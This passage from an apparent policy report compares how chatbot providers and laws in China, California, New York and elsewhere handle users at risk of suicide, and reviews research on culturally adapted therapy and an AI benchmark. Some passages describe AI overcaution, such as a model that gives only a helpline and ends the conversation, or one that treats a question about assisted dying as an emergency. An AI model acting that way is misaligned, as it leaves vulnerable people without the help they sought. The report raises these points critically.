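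Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before any emergency. In focus groups run by Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads a suicide prevention charity, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts also wanted to choose somebody in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, was less sure that the feature would help people who have never told anyone about such thoughts. People seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden on others, and she doubted that a chatbot's prompt would overcome that. She added that a trained clinician helps a patient work out whom to choose, which an app can't replicate.

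### Whether companies call the police

Companies treat threats to others differently from threats of self-harm. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police, but that it might refer a case if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed users at risk of suicide directly to a human helper.

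The word "currently" leaves room for the practice to change, but it appears to have held. OpenAI's description of Trusted Contact includes no step at which staff call the police or an ambulance. The company tells anyone worried about immediate safety to call the emergency services themselves. OpenAI takes a similar approach to other dangers in its Model Spec. In one example, a frightened user reports a stranger outside their home, and OpenAI says the model would overstep by announcing that it is contacting the police.

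A company that doesn't volunteer information to the authorities may still hand it over when legally required. OpenAI reserves the right to share information related to trusted contacts with authorities where the law requires it, or where sharing is necessary to protect "rights, safety, and security". This could include the name of a suicidal user's trusted contact. In a country that punishes people for helping with or encouraging suicide, the contact may have reason to fear for themselves if their name is shared.

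The case for calling the police is that some users will already have begun an attempt. They may have no trusted contact, and a sympathetic reply with a phone number may not be enough. Clinicians can break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether AI systems should do the same. But clinicians know who their patient is and usually know what will happen after they call. A chatbot provider may have only an email address and a rough location, and can't be sure whether the police will bring an ambulance or make an arrest. It will also sometimes flag users who aren't in danger. If the same rule has to apply in every country, not calling the police is easier to defend than calling them, though less so where the emergency services respond well and the provider knows the user's address.

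### Whether a phone number is the right thing to adapt

Critics of this approach can argue that it adapts the least important part of the reply. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians do not regard "call 988" as a safety plan, and that how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. Giving the correct number for Pakistan does not help a person who is too frightened or ashamed to call it.

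Goldberg and Huxley's model of how people come to receive psychiatric care makes the objection more precise. As Saltz and Leibowicz describe it, there are four stages on the way to treatment: someone must recognise the problem, the person must disclose it, someone must refer them, and they must be able to get to the service. People drop out at each stage because of stigma, cost, distance, waiting lists, distrust or fear of what will happen to them. By some counts, more than half of those with a mental health condition never seek treatment. A local number helps with the referral, but the obstacles that differ most between Montreal, Lahore and rural Malawi are mostly at the other stages.

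The common rules can also contain cultural assumptions that a directory of local helplines won't correct. Under the principles OpenAI added for teenagers in December 2025, the model should respond to a credible risk by encouraging the involvement of parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals. That is sensible for most teenagers in most countries. But if a girl's father would beat her for having a boyfriend, the model may be encouraging the involvement of the person who puts her in danger.

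Defenders of the approach can reply that a wrong helpline number is a serious failure and unusually easy to fix. A person who finally decides to call and reaches a dead line may not try again. A provider can test a number by calling it, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model talks about shame in a way that suits Punjabi families. It makes sense to get the numbers right first, particularly when a poor attempt at cultural sensitivity could do harm.

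They can also point out that a model can follow the same rules everywhere and still respond to each person's circumstances. Crisis workers use a method called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which anyone can learn. They ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots might do this too. Persuading someone has to start from whatever is holding them back. If the model asks, someone in Malawi might say they can't afford the call, and someone in Lahore might say their brother is watching them. The model can adapt to both without a separate rule for either country, and without guessing from someone's location what their family is like.

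This second reply is good, but it relies on the user knowing what the obstacles are. A frightened person in Lahore may not know whether a hospital will report them, and the model can't find out by asking them, so someone has to look it up beforehand. The approach would work better if local settings held more than phone numbers. They could include whether attempting suicide is illegal, whether the police come when someone calls an ambulance, what a call costs and which services are confidential. The rules would stay the same everywhere, and the model could give people accurate information about their own country.

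Facts like these would not help the girl who is afraid of her father, because the problem is the rule itself. OpenAI could reword it so that the model asks which adult is safe before suggesting a parent, which would also make it a better rule in Montreal.

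## Following the law of each country

People who want providers to follow local law think a country's own legislature, regulators and courts should decide how a chatbot treats suicidal people there, and that foreign companies should carry out those decisions. They object that OpenAI could rewrite its advice about parents without voters in Pakistan or Malawi having a say. Governments had decided very little until recently, but since 2025 New York, California and China have each set rules for how companion chatbots respond when a user mentions suicide. Those rules differ on whether anyone else should be told.

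### The case for deference

Whether a company should tell a woman that her brother is suicidal depends on how one weighs privacy against family duty and the chance of saving a life, and countries disagree about that. A legislature that gets the balance wrong answers to the people affected and can change the law, while a company in San Francisco answers to its shareholders and customers, few of whom live in Malawi.

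*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin 2026), a comparison of Chinese and American rules by a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes two underlying views of the user. In the American view, AI is a neutral tool, users choose what kind of relationship to have with it, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. In the Chinese view, the user is vulnerable and belongs to a network of relatives and institutions that ought to protect them. A duty to contact the family follows naturally from the Chinese view but looks like an intrusion in the American one. Supporters of deferring to local law would say that a Californian company has no standing to choose between these views for people in Shanghai.

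They can also point out that governments consult on rules before adopting them. China's internet regulator published a draft of its rules in December 2025 and invited comments. By April it had narrowed their scope and removed a provision that critics disliked. Companies seldom hold a similar consultation before adopting a self-harm policy.

This argument depends on the government being accountable to the public, so it is stronger for California, whose legislators face elections, than for China, whose regulators don't. Even in a democracy, a parliament can please the majority while ignoring people who have attempted suicide, because they are a small and mostly silent group.

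The other, practical argument is that a provider that ignores local law may lose the market, leaving its users with no reply at all. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there at the end of March 2023 over privacy, and the service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check. During those weeks, suicidal people in Italy could not turn to ChatGPT, however good its replies were. How much such a loss matters depends on what else people can use. China has plenty of its own chatbots, but a Chichewa speaker may have only one or two foreign models that handle the language, and a provider may leave a small market rather than pay for a legal fight there.

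Obeying the law can also deprive people of services. On the day the Chinese rules took effect, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's main AI services, had recently announced the suspension of their AI agent features. In Chinese apps, these agents are often customised characters that people chat with. The timing suggests that the new rules were one reason for the suspensions, and some of the people who lost a character had probably been confiding in it.

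### China's duty to contact someone

The Chinese rules are called the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* contains a full English translation.

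Article 8 bans content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. Article 12 requires providers to collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration. Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme emotions, the service must promptly produce soothing replies and encourage them to seek help. If the user "clearly expresses an intention to commit self-harm or suicide", the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

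Translators differ on when the second level begins. In *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, it begins when a user clearly shows a life-threatening state, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide. A user who says they plan suicide for a day next week already meets the English threshold, but a provider following the Japanese wording might wait for signs that the person had begun. A cautious company will act on the earlier trigger, because the heaviest fines apply when somebody comes to harm. Both versions also cover self-harm without mentioning suicidal intent, so a provider might telephone the family of someone who has injured herself for years to cope with distress and has no wish to die.

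The December draft went further, requiring a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, called this requirement striking and logistically complicated. They also reported an objection from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, that a stranger suddenly appearing in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text drops the requirement, as Geopolitechs notes.

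Daum's objection still partly applies after the change. Providers must still contact somebody, and a user who believed a conversation was private may now hear from her mother instead of a moderator. A provider could lessen the surprise by warning users in advance, though some might then say less. More people are affected than under the draft, because Article 12 does not distinguish users by age, whereas the draft, by Singer and Sheehan's account, required only minors and elderly people to name a contact when they registered.

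The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character and offer "continuous emotional interaction". They exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants and education, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. Zhang (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, a commentary in Chinese, doubts that a boundary based on type of service can work, because general chatbots such as ChatGPT can also foster dependence and carry a risk of suicide. For example, someone may open a work assistant to fix a spreadsheet and still be using it late at night to talk about a divorce.

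The Measures may not apply to foreign companies. China's earlier regulation on generative AI expressly covers foreign providers, but the Measures don't mention them, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says they are unlikely to apply to offshore providers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China anyway, so Article 13 matters to them mainly because other governments might copy it.

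The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, and one whose violation harms someone's life or health can be fined up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Regulators can also stop new registrations or shut the service down, which would deter a large company far more.

### California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, a companion chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis line or crisis text service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must publish the details on its website. From July 2027, it must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notices it issued, without identifying users. SB 243 doesn't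 require the operator to tell a relative, a doctor or the police.

SB 243 worryingly requires the annual report to describe protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". The legislature presumably wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but a literal reading favours a chatbot that stops responding when someone mentions wanting to die. WHO's view is that asking directly about suicidal thoughts can help. A provider that kept the conversation going would have to read the phrase narrowly, and would want a lawyer's opinion first.

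Anyone injured by a violation of California's law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Singer and Sheehan see this as the main difference from China. California lets companies choose their methods and relies on users to sue when something goes wrong, while China prescribes the methods and has officials check them. Lawsuits can work poorly here, since the injured person may be dead or too unwell to sue, and a family may never learn what the chatbot wrote.

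Under New York's shorter law, an operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and must refer the user to a crisis service, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), an archived copy of the text. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, so two days could cost a company as much as China's largest fine. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund. The law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death", so an operator has to give a suicide hotline even to a user who says she doesn't want to die. The operator can meet this duty and still help her by adding advice about coping with the urge to hurt herself.

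It is unclear whether either law covers a general chatbot. New York's definition requires a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, and it excludes products designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. California's definition requires only that the system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts bots used only for productivity. ChatGPT therefore seems more likely to fall under California's law than New York's. Both laws depend on where the user is, so California's law protects a student from Lahore during a year in Los Angeles but not after the student returns home.

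In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, which adds further protections for children. Known as Adam's Law, it also amends the section of SB 243 that contains the suicide protocol. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's sponsors, describes a duty to notify a parent when a child makes a credible threat of imminent self-harm or is known to have harmed themselves. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A company that chose the second option would have to work out how parental notification applies to adults.

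For children, then, California has moved towards the Chinese approach. For adults the two remain far apart.

### The EU, the UK, Australia and South Korea

Elsewhere, the rules that apply to chatbots contain much less about users in crisis. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, as Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The Act also bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability, which might cover a companion that exploited a lonely user's despair. It contains no general requirement to offer a crisis line.

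Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to assess and reduce the risk that users encounter illegal material, including material that encourages suicide, and to keep children away from content that promotes suicide. Ofcom, the regulator, also expects large search engines to show crisis information in response to searches about suicide. Parliament wrote the Act before chatbots were common, so it covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they make, but not every private conversation with a model. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

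Australia's industry codes took effect for AI companions in March 2026. They require services that could show children sexual, suicide or self-harm material to check users' ages and block it for children. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, although the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. An older Korean law on suicide prevention probably matters more in an emergency, because it allows police and rescue services to request the details of a person at risk from an online service. The provider then doesn't have to decide for itself whom to alert.

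The table compares the main duties. The penalties are maximums, except in California.

| Law | Trigger | Required action | Who is told | Services covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | User clearly expresses intent to self-harm or die by suicide | Step in and offer help | Guardian or emergency contact | Services offering continuous emotional interaction | 200,000 yuan, or closure of the service |
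| California, SB 243 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer to a crisis service | Only the user (for some children, a parent under Adam's Law) | Companion chatbots | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, companion law | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer to a crisis service | Only the user | AI companions with memory that ask personal questions unprompted | $15,000 a day |
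| EU, AI Act | User deals with an AI system | Disclose that it is AI | Only the user | Nearly all chatbots | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Risk of illegal or harmful suicide content | Assess and reduce the risk | Nobody | Chatbots with web search or content sharing | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Australia, industry codes | Risk that children see self-harm material | Check ages and block the material | Nobody | Online services, including AI companions | A$49.5 million |
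| South Korea, AI Basic Act | User deals with generative AI | Disclose that it is AI | Only the user | Generative AI offered to Korean users | 30 million won |

The European, British and Australian penalties could hurt even a very large company, but none of those laws requires a chatbot to give a suicidal adult a helpline number. The laws with the most specific duties towards suicidal adults carry much smaller fines. A provider that considered only legal risk would spend more on age checks and labels than on how its chatbot responds to these users.

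### Laws against helping someone die

Laws against abetment, which means helping or encouraging another person's suicide, are far older. In 2016 Brian Mishara and David Weisstub reviewed the criminal law of 192 countries and found that 142 made abetment an offence. These laws mostly address individuals, such as a relative who supplies the means or a stranger who encourages the suicide.

In England, for example, the Suicide Act 1961 ended the crime of attempting suicide but made it an offence to help someone else do it. A person commits the offence by doing something that could encourage or assist suicide, and intending it to. They don't have to know the other person, and nobody has to die. The maximum sentence is 14 years. In India, abetting a suicide carries up to ten years, and the sentence can be far heavier if the person who died was a child.

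A chatbot can write the kind of thing these laws forbid, but intent would be hard to prove. A model isn't a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to find the required state of mind in the company or someone who works there. Training a model to refuse is good evidence that nobody intended it to encourage suicide. That defence would weaken if staff had read reports of a model urging users to die and left it running. Even then, many courts would see carelessness rather than intent.

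So far, bereaved families have mostly sued in civil court, where they can argue that a product was defective or a company negligent. Singer and Sheehan describe the best-known case, in which a mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her teenage son died by suicide, alleging that an AI character had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled, so there was no verdict on whether a chatbot's words can count as encouragement.

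A provider can obey nearly all abetment laws by ensuring that its model never encourages suicide or explains how to do it. Every large company that publishes a policy on self-harm already has such a rule. Too much caution is the more likely danger. Staying in a conversation with someone who wants to die isn't abetment, but a lawyer worried that staff in Delhi could be prosecuted might prefer a model that gives a helpline number and ends the conversation. That would leave the person without a listener, even though the law is meant to protect them.

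### Where assisted dying is lawful

Laws on assisted dying divide countries on what a model may discuss. Canada, the Netherlands, Belgium, Spain, New Zealand, all six Australian states and several American states let some patients end their lives with medical help. In most other countries, a doctor who gave that help could go to prison.

Suppose a woman in Montreal with advanced cancer asks Claude whether she qualifies for medical assistance in dying, which is part of Quebec's health system. She could ask her doctor the same question. If Claude treats every mention of wanting to die as an emergency, it will give her a suicide hotline number without answering her. Most people would find that insulting, and it might also stop her from asking about pain relief, which she may need more.

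Countries' laws differ on whether assisted dying is suicide. California's End of Life Option Act states that actions taken under it do not constitute suicide for any purpose, so a companion chatbot there can probably explain the Act without producing the "suicide content" that SB 243 restricts. In Australia, however, the Federal Court held in 2023 that "suicide" in the national criminal code includes voluntary assisted dying. A doctor in Victoria who gave a patient certain advice by phone or video could therefore break federal law, although the same advice is lawful in person. Because a chatbot reaches its users only through the internet, its provider would need Australian legal advice before the model said much about assisted dying.

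Canada's criminal code protects health professionals who give people information about lawful medical assistance in dying, but it doesn't mention software. Prosecution over a neutral summary of the rules still seems very unlikely, because telling someone what the law says is different from counselling them to die. However, the wording shows how a legislature can protect a conversation between a patient and a nurse while leaving the legal status of the same conversation with a chatbot unclear.

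Knowing the user's location isn't enough to decide how the model should reply, either. A 24-year-old in Montreal who has just lost his job might ask the same question as the woman with cancer, in the same words. He almost certainly doesn't qualify, and he needs the same response as any suicidal person. The model also needs to know the current law to answer him correctly, because in 2024 Canada's parliament postponed until March 2027 the date when people whose only condition is a mental illness could become eligible.

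A workable rule would let the model say whether assisted dying is legal where the user lives, outline who can apply and suggest asking a doctor. The model would never describe methods. It would first ask what prompted the question, and if the answer pointed to a crisis, it would deal with that before giving any legal information. The rule could be the same in every country, with only the legal facts changing. A user in Lahore, for example, would learn that assisted dying is illegal there, which doesn't put anyone at risk.

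### An adult who asks that nobody be told

Suppose a 35-year-old woman tells a companion chatbot that she intends to end her life this weekend and that nobody must know, least of all her family. The chatbot is popular in both Shanghai and Los Angeles, and its provider has to follow the law in each.

In Shanghai the provider has the name of her emergency contact because it had to ask for one when she registered. Her message clearly expresses an intention, at least under the English version of Article 13, so the service must offer help and the provider must contact that person promptly. Article 13 also requires providers to protect users' privacy, but it makes no exception for an adult who refuses to let the provider contact anyone. Privacy probably affects what the provider can say to that person. Article 16 forbids passing a user's conversations to third parties unless the law provides otherwise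 or the user has expressly agreed. The safest course is to send a short message saying that she may be in danger, without quoting her.

In Los Angeles, the provider must show her a notice with a crisis line. It counts the notice in its annual report, which won't name her. SB 243 doesn't require the provider to tell anyone else, so it can honor her request unless its own policy or another law requires otherwise.

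Either outcome can go badly. In Shanghai, the contact may be the husband she is trying to escape, entered months earlier because the form required a name. In Los Angeles, she may have a sister who would have driven over at once but is never told. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview in which Xin defends the Measures, Xin says the balance between users' autonomy and their protection is a key question that China's approach will have to keep working out in practice.

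A provider that wanted to avoid running two systems might apply the stricter rule everywhere. This works well for some duties, such as reminders, because users lose little by seeing one early. China requires a reminder about session length after two hours of continuous use, and New York requires telling users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. One message every two hours that covers both points would satisfy both laws, and it would also satisfy California's rule for minors if it suggested a break.

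Contacting a relative is different, because a rule that requires it places a stricter duty on the company but also takes away some of the user's privacy. In the European Union, it could be illegal. A statement that someone is suicidal is very likely health data, which EU privacy law gives extra protection. A company can share such data without consent to protect a person's life if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. A woman who is typing in full sentences and saying no doesn't obviously fit that description. Most other exceptions require a specific EU or member-state law, so a Chinese rule wouldn't count. Making every user accept the practice at registration wouldn't be enough either, because consent is rarely valid in Europe when people must give it to use a service.

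If OpenAI's estimate of users at risk still holds, a worldwide duty to contact someone could also require ChatGPT to send 1.8 million messages a week, and false alarms could add 1.2 million more. Human reviewers could catch many of the false alarms, but at five minutes a case they would need 250,000 hours a week, the full-time work of more than 6,000 people.

So the stricter rule can't work everywhere. In both cities, the provider can tell the woman, before she discloses anything sensitive, who might find out. In Shanghai, the app could explain the emergency contact's role at registration, suggest choosing someone she would want with her in a crisis, and make it easy to change the name later. That would comply with Article 13 while reducing its danger. In Los Angeles, the model could ask whether there is one person she could bear to tell, and help her write the message.

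### Where deference stops

Article 13 and SB 243 both set out what a company must do for a person at risk, whereas a law against attempting suicide applies to the person and usually places no duties on the company. The company can therefore meet all its duties under local law without reporting a user who discloses an attempt.

A government that orders providers to report suicidal users for prosecution is a harder case. The order would create a legal duty, which supporters of deference can't dismiss just because they dislike it. But they asked companies to defer for the sake of the people who live under the law, who are entitled to decide how others protect them, and this order would target those people. It also weakens the practical argument for deference, because a chatbot that reports suicidal users to the police may be worse for them than no chatbot. The UN's principles for business also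 weigh against complying.

The same duty can also have different effects in different countries. China doesn't prosecute people for attempting suicide, so a message to an emergency contact there may embarrass or endanger a user at home but shouldn't lead to a criminal charge. If a country that does prosecute them copied Article 13, a user's brother might receive the provider's message and call an ambulance, and the hospital might then inform the police, who could open a criminal case. To tell whether complying would protect users or help prosecute them, the provider would need to know whether hospitals there report patients to the police.

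## Adapting the conversation itself to culture

Chinese and American laws on companion chatbots specify whom a provider must alert and what notice it must show, but they leave most of the conversation to the company. Supporters of the fourth view think the conversation needs to change most. People in different places describe suffering in different words, blame different things for it and consider different kinds of help. A reply that comforts someone in Montreal may mean little to someone in Lahore, even if it is in fluent Urdu and includes the right phone number.

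### Words a literal reader would miss

An idiom of distress is a community's shared way of expressing suffering. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe, for example, talk of *kufungisisa*, or "thinking too much". *Still Standing Inside*, a study of Khoekhoegowab speakers in Namibia, contrasts idioms with psychiatric diagnoses, which are technical terms that leave out a person's circumstances. Idioms convey those circumstances and may carry less stigma.

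Many idioms refer to the body. The anthropologist Inga-Britt Krause described in 1989 how Punjabi speakers talk of a "sinking heart", a sensation in the chest that they may put down to exhaustion, worry or social failure. Suppose a woman in Lahore writes, "My heart sinks every night. The children would be happier at my sister's." Someone who knows the idiom would notice that she may think her children would be better off without her. If the model takes her words literally, as a possible heart complaint and a remark about childcare, it might only suggest a cardiologist. She could indeed have heart trouble, but the other reading gives the model a reason to ask her about it.

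Experts interviewed for *You wished the ground would open and swallow you up* said that some Asian American and Pacific Islander veterans may express suicidal distress through physical complaints. Researchers have called this "hidden suicidal ideation".

### Different questions and suggestions

In 2010, the psychologist Joyce Chu and colleagues combined such differences into a cultural model of suicide with four factors. Cultural sanctions are a community's views on whether suicide is ever acceptable and on what is shameful. Idioms of distress affect whether and how people reveal suicidal thoughts. Minority stress is the strain of discrimination and disadvantage. Social discord is conflict with, or estrangement from, family or community.

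Each factor could change what a model asks. Someone who believes suicidal thoughts are a sin may deny having them but admit to wishing not to wake up. If a woman's family has stopped speaking to her, asking about the quarrel may reveal more than asking about her mood.

*Cultural Considerations in Suicide Risk Assessment with Immigrant and Refugee Populations* reports that 228 of 240 culturally specific research findings (95%) fitted one of Chu's four factors. This shows that the categories are broad, not that they can predict who will attempt suicide. The findings also come from North American research. A Punjabi Muslim who moves from Lahore to Montreal goes from being in the majority to being in a minority, so their risks may change.

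An AI model's suggestions also carry cultural assumptions. *The imperative for culturally specific suicide prevention models beyond the Western gaze* argues that Western suicide prevention treats the self as independent of other people, and so tries to change what goes on inside one person's mind. In East Asian settings where people understand themselves through their families, this can seem to miss the problem. A user there might hear "put yourself first" as advice to be selfish, and respond better to a question about what has changed at home. *Communication about distress and well-being* notes that patients may be put off taking part in consultations when professionals use different terms for distress than they do. A poorly matched suggestion can likewise end a conversation with an AI model, especially since closing an app is easier than walking out of a clinic.

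### Whether adapted treatment works better

Psychologists have tested culturally adapted treatments for decades, mostly for depression and anxiety. They usually report the benefit as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average results measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

*A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions* (Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues, 2016) combined 78 studies with almost 14,000 participants and found an overall benefit of 0.67 standard deviations. That figure overstates the effect of adaptation itself, because more than a third of the studies compared an adapted treatment with no treatment. Only 13%, about ten studies, compared it with the same treatment unadapted. In those studies the benefit was 0.52 standard deviations, which would put the average patient in the adapted group ahead of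 about 70% of the others. Hall and colleagues also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

Other reviews point to a similar or smaller benefit. *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups* (Arundell, Barnett and colleagues, 2021) found an advantage of 0.43 over unadapted active treatments, across 30 comparisons. CIC's *Digest No. 12* (2024) describes an analysis of American and Canadian studies that found a gain of about 0.35 over the unadapted version of the same treatment. *Cultural challenges for adapting behavioral intervention frameworks* (Fischer, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) averaged 24 meta-analyses and got the equivalent of a *g* of roughly 0.5, but could not establish whether more extensive adaptation works better.

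Few studies separate the effect of cultural adaptation from the effect of the therapy itself. *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 trials of adapted cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It found a clear benefit for anxiety but not for depression. However, 12 of the trials compared the therapy only with usual care or a waiting list. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* warns that an adaptation may add nothing, or may do harm if it weakens the part of a treatment that works.

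*Feasibility and Acceptability of Online Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Naeem, Husain and colleagues, 2025) reports a Canadian trial that randomly assigned 146 people of South Asian origin to adapted or standard CBT by video call. Patients who received the adapted version were more satisfied and had a better working relationship with their therapist, but both groups' symptoms improved about equally. The trial was large enough to detect a substantial difference in symptoms, but it could have missed a small one.

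All of this concerns weeks of treatment, usually with a therapist, so it supports adapting a chatbot only indirectly. Self-help programmes are a closer match, but their results conflict. *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders* found larger benefits in the more heavily adapted programmes, but had only nine datasets. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Tandon, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 trials and found that fewer people dropped out of programmes with deeper adaptation. The review compared different trials, so something else may explain the difference, such as the human support that some programmes included. *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions might not be worth the effort* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed programmes that promote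 healthy living and reached the conclusion in its title.

The closest thing to a test of a chatbot's wording failed because too few participants kept using the app. *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme* (Heim, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the same app among 222 Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland and Germany. One was a translation that Albanian speakers had checked. The other added local idioms, an exercise about users' own beliefs about the causes of suffering, and goals that would benefit the family or community. Only five people in one group and six in the other finished the third session. The trial also excluded anyone with serious suicidal thoughts, so it left out the people a self-harm response policy is meant for.

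The Canadian result may be the most useful for a chatbot. The adapted therapy didn't improve symptoms more, but it did better on trust, and a provider wants a suicidal user to feel understood enough to keep talking and accept a referral. It is unknown whether a few well-chosen words from a chatbot can have the same effect.

### Two trials after self-harm in Pakistan

Two large trials in Pakistan tested an adapted therapy on people who had recently harmed themselves. *A culturally adapted manual-assisted problem-solving intervention (CMAP) for adults* (Husain, Kiran and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 901 patients recruited from hospitals and primary care centres in five cities, including Lahore. All the patients received enhanced usual care, which included regular assessments and a monthly phone call. About half also received six one-to-one therapy sessions over three months.

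The therapy came from a British self-help guide. Pakistani mental health professionals translated it into Urdu, and a focus group of doctors, nurses and therapists reviewed its phrases and concepts. They replaced material on alcohol and drugs with more on family conflict, which often comes before self-harm in Pakistan, and added local case stories. The last session included the family.

After a year, 17 people in the therapy group and 23 in the other group had harmed themselves again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At three months, suicidal thoughts had fallen 3.6 points more in the therapy group on a 38-point scale, but by twelve months the groups no longer differed clearly. Both groups had improved a great deal, and the researchers thought regular contact might be one reason.

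The therapy did better with adolescents. Husain, Tofique and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of YCMAP (youth culturally adapted manual assisted problem solving) intervention*, randomly assigned 684 people aged 12 to 18 to a version with up to ten sessions or to enhanced usual care alone. Over the following year, three in the therapy group harmed themselves again, one of whom died by suicide, compared with 15 in the other group. Eight people in the therapy group and two in the other had dropped out of contact. With so few events, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant if all ten had harmed themselves again.

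Neither trial included an unadapted version, so the results can't show how much the adaptation contributed. They do show that a talking therapy with Western origins can help young people in Pakistan once local professionals have reworked it. These patients had a trained therapist under supervision, a crisis plan and a monthly call from a researcher, which is much more than a chatbot offers. But a provider could copy the method of adaptation, in which local clinicians went through the text and changed the subject matter as well as the language. In the adolescent trial, 79% of the young people had told nobody what they were thinking or planning before they harmed themselves. Some in their position may first tell a chatbot, so its wording might matter.

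### A Singaporean test of indirect messages

*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI systems respond when people hint at distress or self-harm instead of stating it. Most of its 10,003 prompts come from Singaporean online forums, and the rest come from public datasets about suicide and self-harm. Some prompts are the original posts with identifying details removed. Language models rewrote the others as opening messages to a support chatbot, searches for help, or answers to a screening form, each in the voice of an invented Singaporean.

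Ten local mental health experts helped design the labels. They pointed out that young people use "barcode" for self-harm scars, so a girl who writes that her cousin saw her barcode means that her cousin saw her scars. Such slang goes out of date quickly. For example, many of the posts are from 2020 and mention "CB", short for "circuit breaker", Singapore's name for its stay-at-home order that year.

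Three peer-support workers and three clinicians then labelled the same 30 cases, recording what the person meant, why they were saying it and how an AI should respond. Within each profession, two people's labels overlapped by only about half on average. They mostly agreed on whether a message showed suicidal intent. Peer-support workers disagreed most about the response, with almost no agreement beyond chance on whether to give advice and little on whether to refer the person elsewhere.

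Tan and colleagues kept these disagreements instead of averaging them. They built an automated imitation of each practitioner, which produced a "reference policy" for every prompt, including a list of what a good reply should do. Five AI systems answered 2,001 of the prompts, once as a peer supporter and once as a clinician. Three other AI models judged the answers. A reply counted as a full match only if it was appropriate and did everything on the list.

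| System | Full match, peer-support policies | Full match, clinician policies | Asked a follow-up question when the policy called for one (peer / clinician) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 65–91% | 37–78% | 74% / 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62–89% | 37–68% | 83% / 71% |
| GLM 5.2 | 51–84% | 33–66% | 73% / 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 44–81% | 29–57% | 68% / 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46–79% | 27–57% | 74% / 64% |

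The ranges show how the same replies scored under three different policies. If a model answers an exhausted student with sympathy and a suggestion for getting through the night, the reply fully matches a policy that calls for sympathy and advice, but not one that also calls for a follow-up question. Policies that call for more elements are therefore harder to match fully. GPT 5.6 Terra's scores under two of the peer-support policies differed by 26 percentage points, but by only 11 when Tan and colleagues gave partial credit.

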